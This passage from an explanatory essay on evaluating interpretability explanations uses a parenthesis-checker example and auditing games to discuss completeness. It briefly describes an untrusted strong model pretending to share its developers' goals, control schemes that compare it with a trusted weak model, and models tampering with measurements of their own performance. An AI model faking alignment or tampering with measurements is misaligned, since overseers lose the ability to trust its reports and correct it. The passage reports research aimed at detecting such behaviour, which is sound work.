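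The parenthesis checker suggests what such a task could look like. Take a string of 40 parentheses made of 19 copies of "()" followed by ")(". It has equal counts, starts correctly and fails the horizon test only at the last position, where the ordinary proportion is 1. Suppose, with an invented figure, that head 0.0 gives 90 percent of its attention there to the earlier parentheses. The adjusted proportion is then

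0.9 × 19/39 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.54

This is barely above the 0.5 threshold. The adjusted explanation therefore predicts that head 2.1 will push only weakly toward rejection, which makes the string a good candidate for fooling the network. If the network still rejected it confidently, researchers would have reason to look for another signal, such as the information at the end marker about the last parenthesis. This result would be easier to interpret than a change in the score from 77 to 84 percent.

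OpenAI's correct prediction that long lists would make its model close too few brackets was a test of this kind.

By the time of his review, Shlegeris had dropped the first half of his proposal because he considered faithful explanations infeasible and no longer saw much value in measuring faithfulness. He recommended that researchers who work with model internals measure their success on practical problems instead. His examples include weak-to-strong generalisation (getting good performance from a strong model that learns from a weaker supervisor) and measurement tampering detection (recognising when a model has interfered with the measurements meant to show whether it did its job).

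Some applications would not require anyone to understand the explanation. Redwood Research had suggested, for example, that a program might compare explanations of why a trusted weak model and an untrusted strong model take similar actions. Differences in the structure of the explanations might reveal that the strong model was only pretending to share its developers' goals. Such applications could still fail if an explanation leaves out something rare.

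An explanation that leaves only a small remainder in the average loss can still omit a mechanism that matters on rare inputs. Suppose a mechanism matters on one input in 10,000, and disrupting it by scrubbing raises the loss on that input by 5. The average loss rises by 0.0005, or about 0.01 percentage points on the parenthesis scale. An explanation could omit the mechanism and still score above 99.9 percent. Conversely, an explanation with a large remainder might describe the one feature that a particular application needs.

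Shlegeris and Greenblatt think recent auditing games support the second possibility. In these games, researchers investigate a model in which others have deliberately hidden a problem. Greenblatt said that the work by Sam Marks and others at Anthropic had so far succeeded by noticing individual active features, without detailed explanations of how the model computes anything. He suspected that quite simple tools would have worked in every case so far.

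Detailed explanations may be unnecessary for finding hidden problems, or the games may be too easy to show when they are needed. Greenblatt noted that the advantage of a complicated method is hard to demonstrate without very good benchmarks, so Redwood had moved towards building the benchmarks first. A successful audit therefore shows that a tool is useful for that audit, but it is only weak evidence that the underlying explanation is complete.

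In 2025 and 2026, *MIB* and the studies that measure completeness still scored how well a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour, while auditing games rewarded whatever helped people find the problem. Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that this is a change of goal that the field has not clearly acknowledged. Greenblatt recalled earlier hopes of decoding entire models into understandable code and asked whether researchers had given up on those hopes. He worried that some organisations, Anthropic in particular, might still plan to rely on interpretability without having worked out how complete the explanations would need to be.
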